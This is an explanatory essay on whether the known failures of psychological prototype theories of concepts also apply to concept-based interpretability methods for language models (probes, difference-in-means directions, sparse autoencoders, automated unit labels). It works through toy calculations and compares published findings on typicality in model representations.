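# What the failures of prototype theories of concepts predict for concept-based interpretability

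## What is a prototype theory, and what does it mean to read part of a model as a concept?

According to a prototype theory, a person's concept of a bird is a mental summary of what birds are typically like, and the person decides whether a new object is a bird by how well it matches that summary. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1970s as a rival to the much older view that concepts are definitions, and it soon attracted objections.

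Researchers in concept-based interpretability, a younger subject, look inside language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, for parts that correspond to concepts, such as a pattern of numbers that goes with refusing a request or with the Golden Gate Bridge. Many of their methods average over examples of a concept or score how well an input matches a pattern. This is close enough to prototype matching that the old objections to prototype theory may also apply to what these methods find.

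### The definitional view

For a long time, the standard view was that a concept is a definition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, a definition in this sense is a set of conditions that are individually necessary (nothing falls under the concept without meeting each of them) and jointly sufficient (anything that meets them all falls under it). For example, something is a bachelor if and only if it is an unmarried man. On this view, as the philosophers Margolis and Laurence describe it, a person decides whether something is a bird by checking whether each constituent of the concept applies, and rules it out if any of them doesn't. A person learns a concept by assembling its constituents.

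The problem for this view is that few concepts have satisfactory definitions. Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier challenged the definition in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), they still have no agreed replacement after dozens of papers. Everyday words are also hard to define. The psychologist James Hampton, in *Concepts as Prototypes*, gives the example of "chair". One could define a chair as a movable object for sitting on that stands on the floor and has a back, but designers keep producing new things to sit on, and it is often unclear whether they are chairs.

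### Robins and penguins

Psychologists had a different complaint, based on data. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch began asking people how good an example of a category various things were. For *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), she gave 209 students lists of 50 to 60 items for each of ten categories, including bird, fruit, furniture, tool and vehicle, and had them rate every item from 1 (a very good example) to 7. As an example, the instructions said that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese is less so, even if you would rather own the Pekinese.

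The students agreed closely. When Rosch split the sample in half at random, the average ratings of the two halves correlated at .97 or better in every category. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of the students gave the top-rated item a score of 1. By this sort of measure, robins are very good examples of birds and penguins are poor ones. The ratings also predicted people's speed, which they control less easily. In experiments from 1973, Rosch had timed people judging sentences such as "A robin is a bird", and they confirmed the sentence faster when the example was a good one.

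On the 1975 scale, a rating of 7 covered both items that fit the category very poorly and items that were not members at all, so a very poor example of a bird and something that isn't a bird could receive the same rating.

In Rosch and Mervis (1975), *Family Resemblances*, subjects listed the attributes of various category members. The most typical members shared the most attributes with other members and the fewest with members of neighbouring categories. A theory built on resemblance can therefore explain why people rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, and it can also explain the response times. The definitional view explains neither, though it is consistent with both, since a penguin could meet every condition for being a bird and still strike people as an odd one.

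### The prototype as a weighted sum

In the version that Hampton sets out, a person compares an object with the stored prototype, arrives at a degree of match, and includes the object in the category if the match is above some criterion. The simplest way to write this down is as a sum. Let each property in the prototype have a weight w that reflects its importance, and let f(x) be 1 if object x has the property and 0 if it does not. Then

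score(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

and x is a member of the category if its score reaches a threshold. Here is a toy prototype for "bird", with invented weights, and three birds to try it on.

| Property | Weight | Robin | Eagle | Penguin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| has feathers | 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| flies | 3 | yes | yes | no |
| has wings | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| sings | 2 | yes | no | no |
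| is small | 1 | yes | no | no |
| **Score** | | **12** | **9** | **6** |

With a threshold of 5, all three are birds. The robin exceeds the threshold by 7, the eagle by 4 and the penguin by 1, and in this model a larger margin means a more typical bird. The same score therefore determines both whether something is a bird and how typical a bird it is.

A bat flies (3), has wings (2) and is small (1), which also makes 6, so with these weights no threshold counts the penguin as a bird without also counting the bat. Raising the weight on feathers from 4 to 6 brings the penguin to 8 and leaves the bat at 6, so a threshold of 7 separates them. Prototype theorists have a principled reason to make this change. In the original version of the theory, a property's weight depends on how well it distinguishes members from non-members, and among living animals only birds have feathers. Hampton (2017),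 in *Compositionality and Concepts*, uses a simpler version in which a concept has three equally weighted features and any two are enough for membership.

The model also predicts that items whose scores fall near the threshold will be hard to classify. This fits a study by McCloskey and Glucksberg, described by Hampton, in which people who repeated a sorting task some weeks later changed their minds about atypical items as much as 25% of the time. The model can also explain why people describe birds as flying animals even though they know that some birds don't fly. People can't state a rule for what counts as a bird because many different combinations of properties reach the threshold, and no short rule covers them all.

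A prototype is a summary of a category, not its single best example. A summary of apples has to allow for red, green, brown and yellow, although an apple with all four colours would be strange. Typicality effects alone don't show that people use prototypes. Hampton reports that Rosch herself warned against this inference in 1978 and doubted that people represent concepts by prototypes at all. Similarly, if a language model responded more strongly to robins than to penguins, that alone would not establish that it contains a bird prototype.

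One reason is that other theories can explain the same effects. Exemplar theorists suppose that people compare a new object with particular instances they remember, rather than with a summary of the category. On theory-based accounts, a concept is like a term in a scientific theory and carries beliefs about causes, which is why even children judge that a dog is still a dog after a surgeon has made it look like a raccoon. Atomists hold that a concept like "bird" has no internal structure and gets its content from its relation to the world.

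### Activations and directions

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, the activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, a layer receives a list h from the layer before and adds to it twice:

h′ = h + Attn(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from other tokens, so the list of numbers for "bank" can differ between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. The MLP step is a small network that works on each token separately. We can also think of a list of d numbers as a point in a d-dimensional space, called the activation space, which is where researchers look for concepts.

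An obvious place to start is the neuron, a single number in such a list. Unfortunately many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that have nothing to do with each other, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Most methods therefore assume that a concept lies along a direction in activation space, meaning a particular mixture of all the numbers at once. On this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, a direction φ represents a concept if two things hold. The product φ · h (multiply matching entries and add up the results) measures approximately how strongly the concept is present, and adding φ to the activation pushes the model's output towards the concept. In its strong form the hypothesis is that a whole activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

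h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

The weaker form, that some concepts lie along directions, has decent support. Simple classifiers find such directions for many concepts in many models, and adding these directions to a model's activations changes what it writes. The strong form looks doubtful, since researchers have found representations that spread over several interacting subspaces or follow curved surfaces. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

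They also define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different instances or contexts. It need not have a name in any human language, but they expect it to stay fairly stable, so that "financial institution" is the same concept wherever it appears. This definition is thin by the standards of the psychological debate. For example, it leaves open whether a direction for "bird" should respond as strongly to penguins as to robins.

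Here, a *unit* is any single item inside a model that researchers read as a concept, whether a neuron, a direction, or a feature learned by a sparse autoencoder. Its *label* is the word or phrase researchers attach to it. A *readout* is the inference from the unit's activity to the claim that the model is representing, or using, the concept the label names.

### Three ways of finding a direction

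Suppose a researcher wants a unit for birds. One option is a linear probe. The researcher collects passages, marks which ones are about birds, records the model's activations on all of them, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart:

probability of "bird" = g(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w, one for each number in the activation h, and the offset b. The function g then maps w · h + b to a probability between 0 and 1. With the usual choice of g, this probability exceeds one half exactly when w · h exceeds −b. The probe therefore compares a weighted sum with a threshold, as the bird table does, but it sums activation values instead of properties such as feathers.

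An accurate probe shows that the information can be recovered, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned something that merely accompanies birds in the training passages, such as talk of trees. One standard check is to train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's. If the difference is small, the first probe's accuracy means little.

A second option skips the training. The researcher averages the activations on bird passages, averages the activations on other passages, and subtracts:

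v = mean of h on bird passages − mean of h on other passages

This is the difference-in-means direction, and its first term is almost literally a prototype. Barez and colleagues use the example of refusal, with one set of prompts that lead the model to refuse and a matched set that it should answer. The product v · h then measures how far a new activation h lies along the refusal direction. The researcher can also *steer* the model by replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Such interventions strongly change how readily a model refuses, which is evidence that the direction has a causal role, though not that it fully accounts for refusal. Barez and colleagues warn that other structures may matter too.

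Both methods require someone to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a separate, small network that learns a large stock of directions, chosen so that a few of them added together approximately rebuild any given activation. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, at that time Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. In slightly simplified notation, their SAE consists of

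- the activity of feature i: fᵢ(h) = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)
- the rebuilt activation: ĥ = c + f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + …
- the quantity that training minimises, on average over many activations: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(h)‖dᵢ‖

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so a feature is active only when its weighted sum eᵢ · h exceeds −bᵢ. The first part of the training quantity penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activity, which keeps most features inactive most of the time. λ sets the balance between the two penalties. Each feature has one direction for detection (eᵢ) and another for reconstruction (dᵢ). Templeton and colleagues call dᵢ the feature's direction.

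Their largest SAE had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on a given token on average. The reconstructed activations captured at least 65% of the variance in the originals, but missed a good deal of what the model computes. About 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. More recent designs enforce sparsity in other ways. JumpReLU SAEs, for instance, learn a separate activation threshold for each feature, and top-k SAEs keep only the k most active features on each token.

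SAEs have not replaced the simpler methods. Probes and other supervised methods often detect concepts better than SAE features do when labelled examples are available. Barez and colleagues recommend SAEs mainly for exploration, when nobody knows in advance which concepts to look for.

### How a unit gets its label

A probe has a label from the start because someone chose its training examples, but an SAE feature is identified only by a number after training, and someone has to work out what it responds to. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey the ways of doing this, most of which follow one pattern. Researchers run the model over a large body of text and collect the passages on which the unit is most active. They give these passages to another language model and ask it for a short description of what the unit detects, such as "legal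 clauses" or "references to the 1980s". To test the description, they give it to a further model, the simulator, along with some new text, and the simulator predicts how active the unit will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

When Bills and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, they had GPT-4 describe the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, roughly one in three hundred, scored 0.8 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Templeton and colleagues later found that descriptions predicted the activity of 100 random SAE features significantly better than that of 100 random neurons.

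Another way to score a label is to have the simulator judge only whether a passage would activate the unit at all. Some researchers measure how cleanly the unit separates passages that fit the label from those that do not. Others intervene on the unit and check whether the model's output changes as the label implies it should, which Feldhus and Kopf consider the most rigorous kind of test. Most automated scores remain correlational, however, and a high score may partly reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns.

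Templeton and colleagues illustrate each SAE feature with examples from the 20 passages that activate it most. For the best-known feature, these examples all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, so the bridge became its label. The feature's strongest activations are essentially all on references to the bridge, but it also activates more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. The researchers suggest several possible reasons: the feature may respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ones, activation strength may reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or the SAE may have separated its features imperfectly. When they set the feature to ten times its maximum value, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, so the label also fits the feature's effect on what the model writes.

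Most of this evidence concerns *specificity*, which is whether the concept is present when the unit is active. *Sensitivity* is the share of relevant texts on which the unit becomes active. A unit that responded only to songbirds would have perfect specificity under the label "bird" but poor sensitivity. Templeton and colleagues had more difficulty measuring sensitivity, because it is hard to generate texts about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they confirmed that the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds strongly to the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages. This is some reassurance, but those sentences are very central examples of text about the bridge, so the check doesn't show whether the feature also responds to less typical ones.

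### Four problems for prototypes

Critics of prototype theory have pressed four main problems.

- Prototypes do not combine by rule: the typical pet fish is something like a goldfish, which resembles neither the typical pet nor the typical fish.
- Typicality is not membership, since a penguin is a poor example of a bird and is nonetheless fully a bird.
- Both typicality and membership shift with context, so that, to take an example from Hampton, "fish" may include squid and oysters in a kitchen but not in a biology class.
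- A stereotype is not what a word means: people may picture a grandmother as old and grey-haired, but what makes someone a grandmother is having a grandchild.

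## Why would problems with a theory of human concepts carry over to model units?

Most of the problems with prototype theories don't depend on anything specific to humans, so they can also apply to a direction in activation space, even though it is not a human concept. They arise from condensing a category into one summary, scoring every item by how well it matches, and setting a cutoff score for membership. If a unit in a language model works the same way, it should have the same problems.

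The argument therefore applies only to the extent that units resemble prototypes. The resemblance is exact for difference-in-means directions and looser for logistic probes and SAE features. Whether the model's own concepts resemble prototypes is an open question.

### Difference-in-means as prototype matching

In the simplest spatial version of prototype theory, items are points and a category's prototype is the average of its members. Under this model, as summarised in *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning* (2024), people assign a new item to the category with the closest prototype.

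To apply this rule to a language model, let p be the average activation on bird passages and q the average on other passages. A new activation h counts as "bird" if it is closer to p than to q:

‖h − p‖² < ‖h − q‖²

Multiplying out both squares gives

h·h − 2p·h + p·p < h·h − 2q·h + q·q

The quadratic term h·h appears on both sides and cancels. Rearranging what is left gives

(p − q)·h > (p·p − q·q)/2

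The left side is v·h, where v = p − q is the difference-in-means direction. The right side is v·m, where m = (p + q)/2 is the midpoint between the two averages. So a difference-in-means direction with its threshold at the midpoint classifies every possible activation the same way as the nearest-prototype rule. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which looks for activations that predict whether a model follows the user's or the system's instructions, uses this threshold.

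Suppose each activation has two numbers, the bird average is p = (5, 2), and the other average is q = (1, 0). Then v = (4, 2), the midpoint is (3, 1), and the threshold is 4×3 + 2×1 = 14.

| Passage about | Activation h | Squared distance to p | Squared distance to q | v·h | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a robin | (6, 3) | 2 | 34 | 30 | bird |
| a penguin | (3, 2) | 4 | 8 | 16 | bird |
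| a bat | (4, −2) | 17 | 13 | 12 | not a bird |

In every row, the gap between the two distances is twice the gap between v·h and 14.

The match extends to probabilities. *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) uses a model from psychology in which similarity falls off exponentially with squared distance, and the chance that a person picks a category depends on that category's share of the total similarity. With two categories, that chance is g(2γ(v·h − v·m)), where γ measures how consistently people choose and g is the logistic function. This is the formula for a linear probe with weights 2γv.

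The score measures how far an activation lies in the bird direction, not how close it is to the prototype. The bird average scores 24, less than the robin's 30, and an activation of (9, 4) would score 44 despite being much further from the average. The passages with the highest scores, which researchers often use to label a unit, may therefore be exaggerated cases rather than typical ones.

### Logistic probes and SAE features

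A logistic probe is trained to separate the two groups, so its direction also depends on how much the activations vary within each group. Suppose that, in both groups, the first number has variance 4 and the second 0.5. A good separator gives less weight to the noisier number. Dividing each entry of v by the corresponding variance gives w = (1, 4), with a midpoint threshold of 7. The two directions can now classify the same activation differently. For example, (6, 0) counts as a bird using v, because its score of 24 is above the threshold of 14, but not using w, because its score of 6 is below 7.

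This is still prototype matching in a sense, with a distance that discounts noisy dimensions, and Battleday and colleagues count it among their prototype models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) points out that logistic regression converges to this adjusted direction if both groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread. But researchers often have fewer examples than the activation has dimensions. In that case, if the groups are separable and the training penalty is weak, the probe moves towards the direction with the widest margin. That direction depends only on the examples closest to the boundary, which for birds would presumably be more like penguins than robins.

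The difference can be large. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions between the adjusted one and the plain difference in means, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The directions at the probing end had a cosine of only 0.25–0.46 with the difference in means (1 would be the same direction, 0 a right angle). The best direction scored a random example of the concept above a random non-example 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference in means. In steering, however, the best truthfulness probe shifted the models' answers only 21–64% as much as the difference in means did, at an equal side effect on unrelated text. So the unit that most resembles a prototype was the weaker detector but the stronger steering direction. These results are for directions computed by formula, and trained probes may differ somewhat.

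Every linear probe can be described as a nearest-prototype rule, since one can always pick two points that mirror each other across its boundary and call them prototypes. But those points need not be the average of anything, so the analogy between linear probes in general and prototype theory rests on a weaker similarity. In both, a single weighted sum ranks the items and classifies them.

SAE features share this too, but SAE training uses no bird labels and computes no average of bird passages. It doesn't penalize a "bird" feature for staying inactive on a penguin if other features can reconstruct the activation. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that standard ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can only pick out regions on one side of a flat boundary, so they rely on such a boundary being able to separate each concept from the rest. Top-k SAEs instead rely on concepts differing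 by angle. The paper also introduces SpaDE, an SAE variant that uses distances to learned prototypes and is therefore closer to prototype theory than the SAEs in common use.

A more basic disanalogy affects all these methods. The toy bird prototype scored properties such as feathers and flight, whereas a unit scores an activation that many layers of computation have already shaped. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017), which derives the same cancellation for classifiers that learn from a few examples, suggests that a simple distance rule works well because the network can do the complicated computation beforehand. Suppose a model had already computed whether something is a bird and stored the result in a single coordinate, with 1 for every bird, including penguins, and 0 for everything else. If the two groups of passages were otherwise alike on average, the difference-in-means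 direction would point along that coordinate, and robins and penguins would score the same.

So prototype-like units don't guarantee prototype-like behaviour. Typicality causes problems only if the activations also place atypical members closer to the boundary. Two theoretical results suggest different answers about whether they do.

### Typicality in a linear network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network simple enough to solve exactly, with one hidden layer and no non-linear steps. Given an item such as a canary, it learns to predict the item's properties, such as that it can fly. If training starts from small random weights and proceeds slowly, the hidden layer develops one axis for each major distinction in the data. With a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one axis separates animals from plants,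 another the bird from the fish, and another the flower from the tree.

Saxe and colleagues define an item's typicality as its position along such an axis. Write tᵢ for the typicality of item i, wₘ for the weight of property m, and fₘ(i) for whether item i has that property. For a given axis, the trained network satisfies

- tᵢ = k Σₘ wₘ fₘ(i)
- wₘ = k Σᵢ tᵢ fₘ(i)

where k is a constant. The first equation is the weighted sum from the toy bird table, up to scale. The second says that the weights, which make up the prototype, are an average of the items' properties that gives typical items more influence. This looks circular, but the data determine both sides at once. For example, take only a robin and a penguin and two properties, feathers (which both have) and flight (which only the robin has). On the strongest axis the robin's typicality is 0.85 and the penguin's is 0.53, while feathers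 get a weight of 0.85 and flight 0.53.

Gradual learning produces the gradation without anyone choosing a prototype or averaging over examples, and more typical items produce larger responses in the network's output. However, the theory doesn't supply a boundary. Typical birds lie at one end of the bird–fish axis, typical fish at the other, and a rose near the middle, but nothing on the axis marks where the bird category ends.

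It is unclear how much of this applies to language models, which are non-linear and learn by predicting text rather than lists of properties. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, raise this objection to earlier theories based on supervised learning, and derive similar axes from how often words occur near each other. Their axes first split animals from plants, then birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this pattern in word2vec, an older method for representing words as vectors, and in the vectors that the language model Gemma 2B uses to score possible next words. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) also derives concept axes from data on which words follow which contexts.

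This supports the idea that category axes arise in language models, but not that typicality does. In Nava and Wyart's idealised model, all words at the same level of a branch lie equally far along the axis that separates that branch from its neighbour, so a robin and a penguin would be equally typical birds. Any difference in typicality would have to come from irregularities in word statistics that the idealised model leaves out.

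### Probabilities instead of resemblance

The other result gives the activations a different meaning. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, assume that hidden variables, such as tense, topic or sentiment, generate both a context and the word that follows it. They argue that a model trained to predict the next word will then have final-layer activations of approximately this form:

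h ≈ Aℓ + b

Here ℓ contains the log probability, given the context, of each possible value of each concept, and A and b are fixed. A suitable linear probe could then recover the probability that a given concept is present.

If this is right, activations track how certain the text makes it that something is a bird, and resemblance to a typical bird matters only as evidence. A passage about a penguin can make this as certain as a passage about a robin. Activations would still be graded, because some texts leave more doubt than others. A linear probe could give noticeably different scores even to two passages that both leave almost no doubt, since a probability of 0.99 corresponds to log-odds of 4.6 and 0.999 to log-odds of 6.9. A researcher could easily mistake this difference in scores for a difference in typicality.

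The two results therefore lead to different testable predictions. If Saxe and colleagues are right, a penguin should lie closer to the middle of the bird axis than a robin because it shares fewer properties with other birds. If Liu and colleagues are right, that gap should vanish when two passages make it equally certain that each animal is a bird.

Their result, however, treats each concept as having a definite value, which assumes sharp membership. It also requires the context to settle those values almost completely, which excludes the borderline cases that motivated prototype theory. Finally, it requires different next words to imply nearly the same distribution over concepts. The proof uses this condition to remove an unwanted term, but the same bound also shrinks the term that is supposed to carry the concepts. It is therefore safer to treat the formula as a plausible model than as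 a guarantee.

The experiments moderately support it. Features from Liu and colleagues' method correlated at roughly 0.70–0.80 with supervised estimates of 27 concepts, compared with 0.60–0.70 for SAE features. But most of those concepts are grammatical changes or translations, such as "accept" to "accepts", where the question of typicality hardly arises.

### The model, the unit and the label

The claim that concepts in language models are like prototypes could mean several things. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that researchers use "feature" both for a part of the model and for the property that this part represents. Philosophers call the part the *vehicle* and what it represents the *content*. Separating the model's concepts from both the unit and its label leaves three claims:

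- **The model:** the model's own concepts are prototypes, so it sorts and reasons about things by their resemblance to typical cases.
- **The unit:** a particular unit is a prototype-like detector, whatever the rest of the model does.
- **The label:** the words attached to the unit describe only typical cases of what the unit responds to.

A model's behavior, the unit a researcher identifies with a concept, and the unit's label can each reflect a different range of cases. A model could answer every question about penguins correctly even though a researcher's "bird" direction doesn't respond to them, because the model relies on something else. Or a unit could respond to all birds but be labeled "songbirds" because songbirds dominated the examples that activated it most strongly.

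Battleday and colleagues collected over 500,000 human judgments of 10,000 photographs and tried to predict them from the activations of image-recognition networks. Prototype models did better than exemplar models, which had dominated laboratory research. But the prototype models did well only with activations from networks trained to classify images, and not with hand-designed features or an unsupervised network. Their success may reflect the feature space they used, and doesn't show that people or the networks store prototypes.

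The gap between typicality and membership mainly affects the unit, because a single score has to represent both. The failure of prototypes to combine affects the unit and possibly the model. If only the units are prototype-like, the model may handle "pet fish" correctly while a researcher who reads its "pet" and "fish" units gets the wrong idea. If the model itself computes with prototypes, its answers should be less accurate too. Context affects the unit and whether one label can fit it everywhere. The analogy is weaker here than for the other problems, because attention has already adjusted the activation to its context before the unit's score is computed. The difference between stereotype and meaning affects the label, and also the unit if its training examples were stereotyped.

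So most of the problems for interpretability arise if the units or their labels are prototype-like, even if language models don't think in prototypes. The table gives the prediction that follows from each problem and a result that would count decisively against that prediction if it held across many units, not just a few favourable ones.

| Problem | Prediction for units | Result that would refute it |
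| --- | --- | --- |
| Typicality is not membership | A "bird" unit responds less to penguins than to robins, and misses some clear members or accepts some similar non-members | When the text makes membership equally clear, the unit responds equally to typical and atypical members, and stays silent on lookalikes such as bats |
| Prototypes do not combine by rule | The activity of "pet" and "fish" units does not determine whether or how the model represents a pet fish | One fixed rule, applied to the activity of two units, predicts the model's representation of new combinations and its answers about them, including cases like "pet fish" |
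| Typicality and membership shift with context | A unit found in one kind of text picks out different things, or has different effects, in another | The same direction and threshold detect the same category, and steering has the same effect, across contexts that the researcher did not use to find the unit |
| A stereotype is not a meaning | Labels describe what usually accompanies a concept, and fail where this differs from what the concept requires | A "grandmother" label predicts the unit's activity equally well for a grandmother of 38 and for an old, grey-haired woman without grandchildren |

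## Do model representations track typicality or membership?

Language models group words into roughly the categories that people use, but similarity scores from their internal representations mostly don't match how typical people consider each member. This matters for the prediction that a "bird" unit will respond less to penguins than to robins, because that prediction assumes the activations contain a typicality gradient.

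Researchers disagree about how typicality relates to membership, even in people, and what a test on a model can show depends on that relation.

### Odd numbers

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) studied typicality in categories that clearly have definitions. A whole number is odd if dividing it by two leaves a remainder of one, and all odd numbers meet this definition equally. People still rate some odd numbers as better examples than others. According to Hampton, the ratings most probably reflect how simple and familiar the numbers are, though he also points to some counter-evidence.

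This means that graded ratings alone can't show that membership is graded, though it doesn't refute prototype theory for "bird" or "furniture", which may have no definition. Similarly, if an "odd number" unit in a model responded more strongly to 7 than to 4,319, that alone wouldn't show that the model treats 4,319 as only partly odd.

Osherson and Smith (1981) suggested that a concept has a core, which defines what belongs to the category, and characteristic features, which help people identify members quickly. For "grandmother", the core would be a woman with a grandchild, and grey hair would be a characteristic feature. On this view, typicality depends only on the characteristic features, so a penguin can be very atypical and still be fully a bird. Prototype theory would then explain how people recognise birds but not what makes something a bird.

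If typicality and membership have different sources, it should be possible to separate them. Rips (1989) reported cases where people found an item more typical of one category but a better member of another. Hampton says these results have not held up well in replications, including one of his own from 2007.

### Hampton's threshold model

Hampton's alternative keeps typicality and membership on a single scale, as the weighted sum does, but the threshold varies between people, and from one occasion to the next for the same person. If s(x) is the similarity of an item x to the prototype, and the threshold follows a normal distribution with mean t and standard deviation σ, then

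probability of "yes" = Φ((s(x) − t) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

Take the toy scores for birds, where the robin had 12, the eagle 9 and the penguin 6, and suppose that t = 5 and σ = 2. The robin gets a "yes" more than 99.9% of the time, the eagle 98% and the penguin 69%. The robin leads the eagle by three points and the eagle leads the penguin by three points, but the first gap changes the chance of a "yes" by only 2 percentage points and the second by 29. So typicality matters a lot near the threshold and hardly at all far above it. (Real people almost always accept penguins as birds, so a realistic version would place penguins further above the threshold.)

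Under the model, therefore, robins and ostriches are both clearly birds. Hampton claims that whatever makes a robin a more typical bird than an ostrich also makes ten-pin bowling more of a sport than billiards, and that for sports it affects what people accept as true.

The main evidence comes from experiments that Hampton and colleagues published in 2006. They gave people lists of 24 items for each of eight vague categories, such as tools, fish and sport. About half the items on each list were borderline. Some people simply sorted the items, then sorted them again three or four weeks later. Others imagined they were advising a government agency, for example on how to tax furniture, and that it was important to classify correctly. Another group sorted items for something like a library index or a mail-order catalogue, where other people would need to find them.

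The official setting didn't make people's answers more consistent or less dependent on typicality, which it should have done if they had a strict definition they could fall back on. In all conditions, the probability that people accepted an item correlated at about 0.95 with its rated typicality, as high as the reliability of the measurements allowed. Having people read the instructions aloud and reflect on them made no difference either.

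This is strong evidence about vague categories but weaker evidence about categories with few borderline cases, such as birds or odd numbers. The lists also ran from clear members to clear non-members, with typicality ratings for all of them. This wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. Among clear members alone, even the threshold model predicts that acceptance will barely vary.

### Categories without typicality

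In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison between human typicality data and the internal representations of language models. They digitised two datasets by Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, and used them to test more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

For every item, they took a vector from each model. The *static* vector comes from the model's input table, before any layer has processed the word. The *contextual* vector comes from a later layer while the model reads a sentence such as "This is a robin." When a word had several tokens, they averaged their vectors.

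They then looked for categories with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into k groups so that each point is closest to the average of its own group. They set k to the number of human categories and measured how well the resulting groups matched the human ones with adjusted mutual information (AMI). An AMI of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than chance. The average AMI was about 0.45 for static vectors and 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times its size.

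These AMI figures need some caution. An appendix table lists static scores for individual models and datasets, and none is above 0.29, which seems inconsistent with an average of 0.45. The table also gives negative values for normalised mutual information, which can't be negative, so its columns may be mislabelled.

To measure typicality, Shani and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the vectors for an item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird":

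cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

They compared the results with the human ratings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Word2Vec and the similar GloVe use static vectors, which means each word has one fixed vector.

| Model | Rosch 1973 (48 items) | Rosch 1975 (552 items) | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 (449 items) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
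| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| GloVe | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.08 | 0.15 | −0.01 |

Most of the modern text-generating models scored below 0.2 on typicality. The layer that best separated the categories usually scored even lower. For BERT-large, the scores at that layer dropped to −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03 on the three datasets.

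Shani and colleagues explain this by saying that language models compress information more aggressively than people do. As evidence, they score each grouping by adding two terms: how many bits of information an item's group gives about which item it is, and the average squared distance between the items' vectors and the average of their group. A lower score is better, and the k-means groups score lower than the human categories. But k-means chooses its groups to make those squared distances small, whereas people formed their categories without reference to the model's vectors. The comparison therefore favours the k-means groups from the start, so it is weak evidence about whether models and people have different strategies.

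### Is similarity to the category word a fair test?

Cosine similarity to the category word probably understates how much typicality information the models have, partly because the correlations seem to pool items from different categories. Shani and colleagues report one correlation per dataset, and for the 1975 data they count a value as low as 0.084 as statistically significant. A correlation that small needs around 550 items to be significant, which is almost exactly the whole dataset.

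Pooling items from different categories can hide a model's perfect ordering within each category. Suppose a model's similarity to "bird" is 0.6 for a robin, 0.5 for an eagle and 0.4 for a penguin, and its similarity to "vehicle" is 0.3 for a car, 0.2 for a bus and 0.1 for a sled. If people rate the three items in each category 3, 2 and 1, the model's order matches theirs in both. But the rank correlation across all six items is only 0.48, because the model's similarities are higher for all the birds than for all the vehicles. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) avoids this by evaluating each category separately. In nearly all categories, the probabilities its models gave to items correlated with Rosch's typicality data.

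Another problem is that a word differs from the category it names. "Bird" is used in ways particular to the word, and many words have senses that people ignore when they judge typicality. *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks* (2023) found that separating the senses brings a model's typicality predictions closer to human rankings. Shani and colleagues argue that ambiguity can't explain their results, since the median word in their data has two senses. But their sentence "This is a saw." doesn't show which sense is meant.

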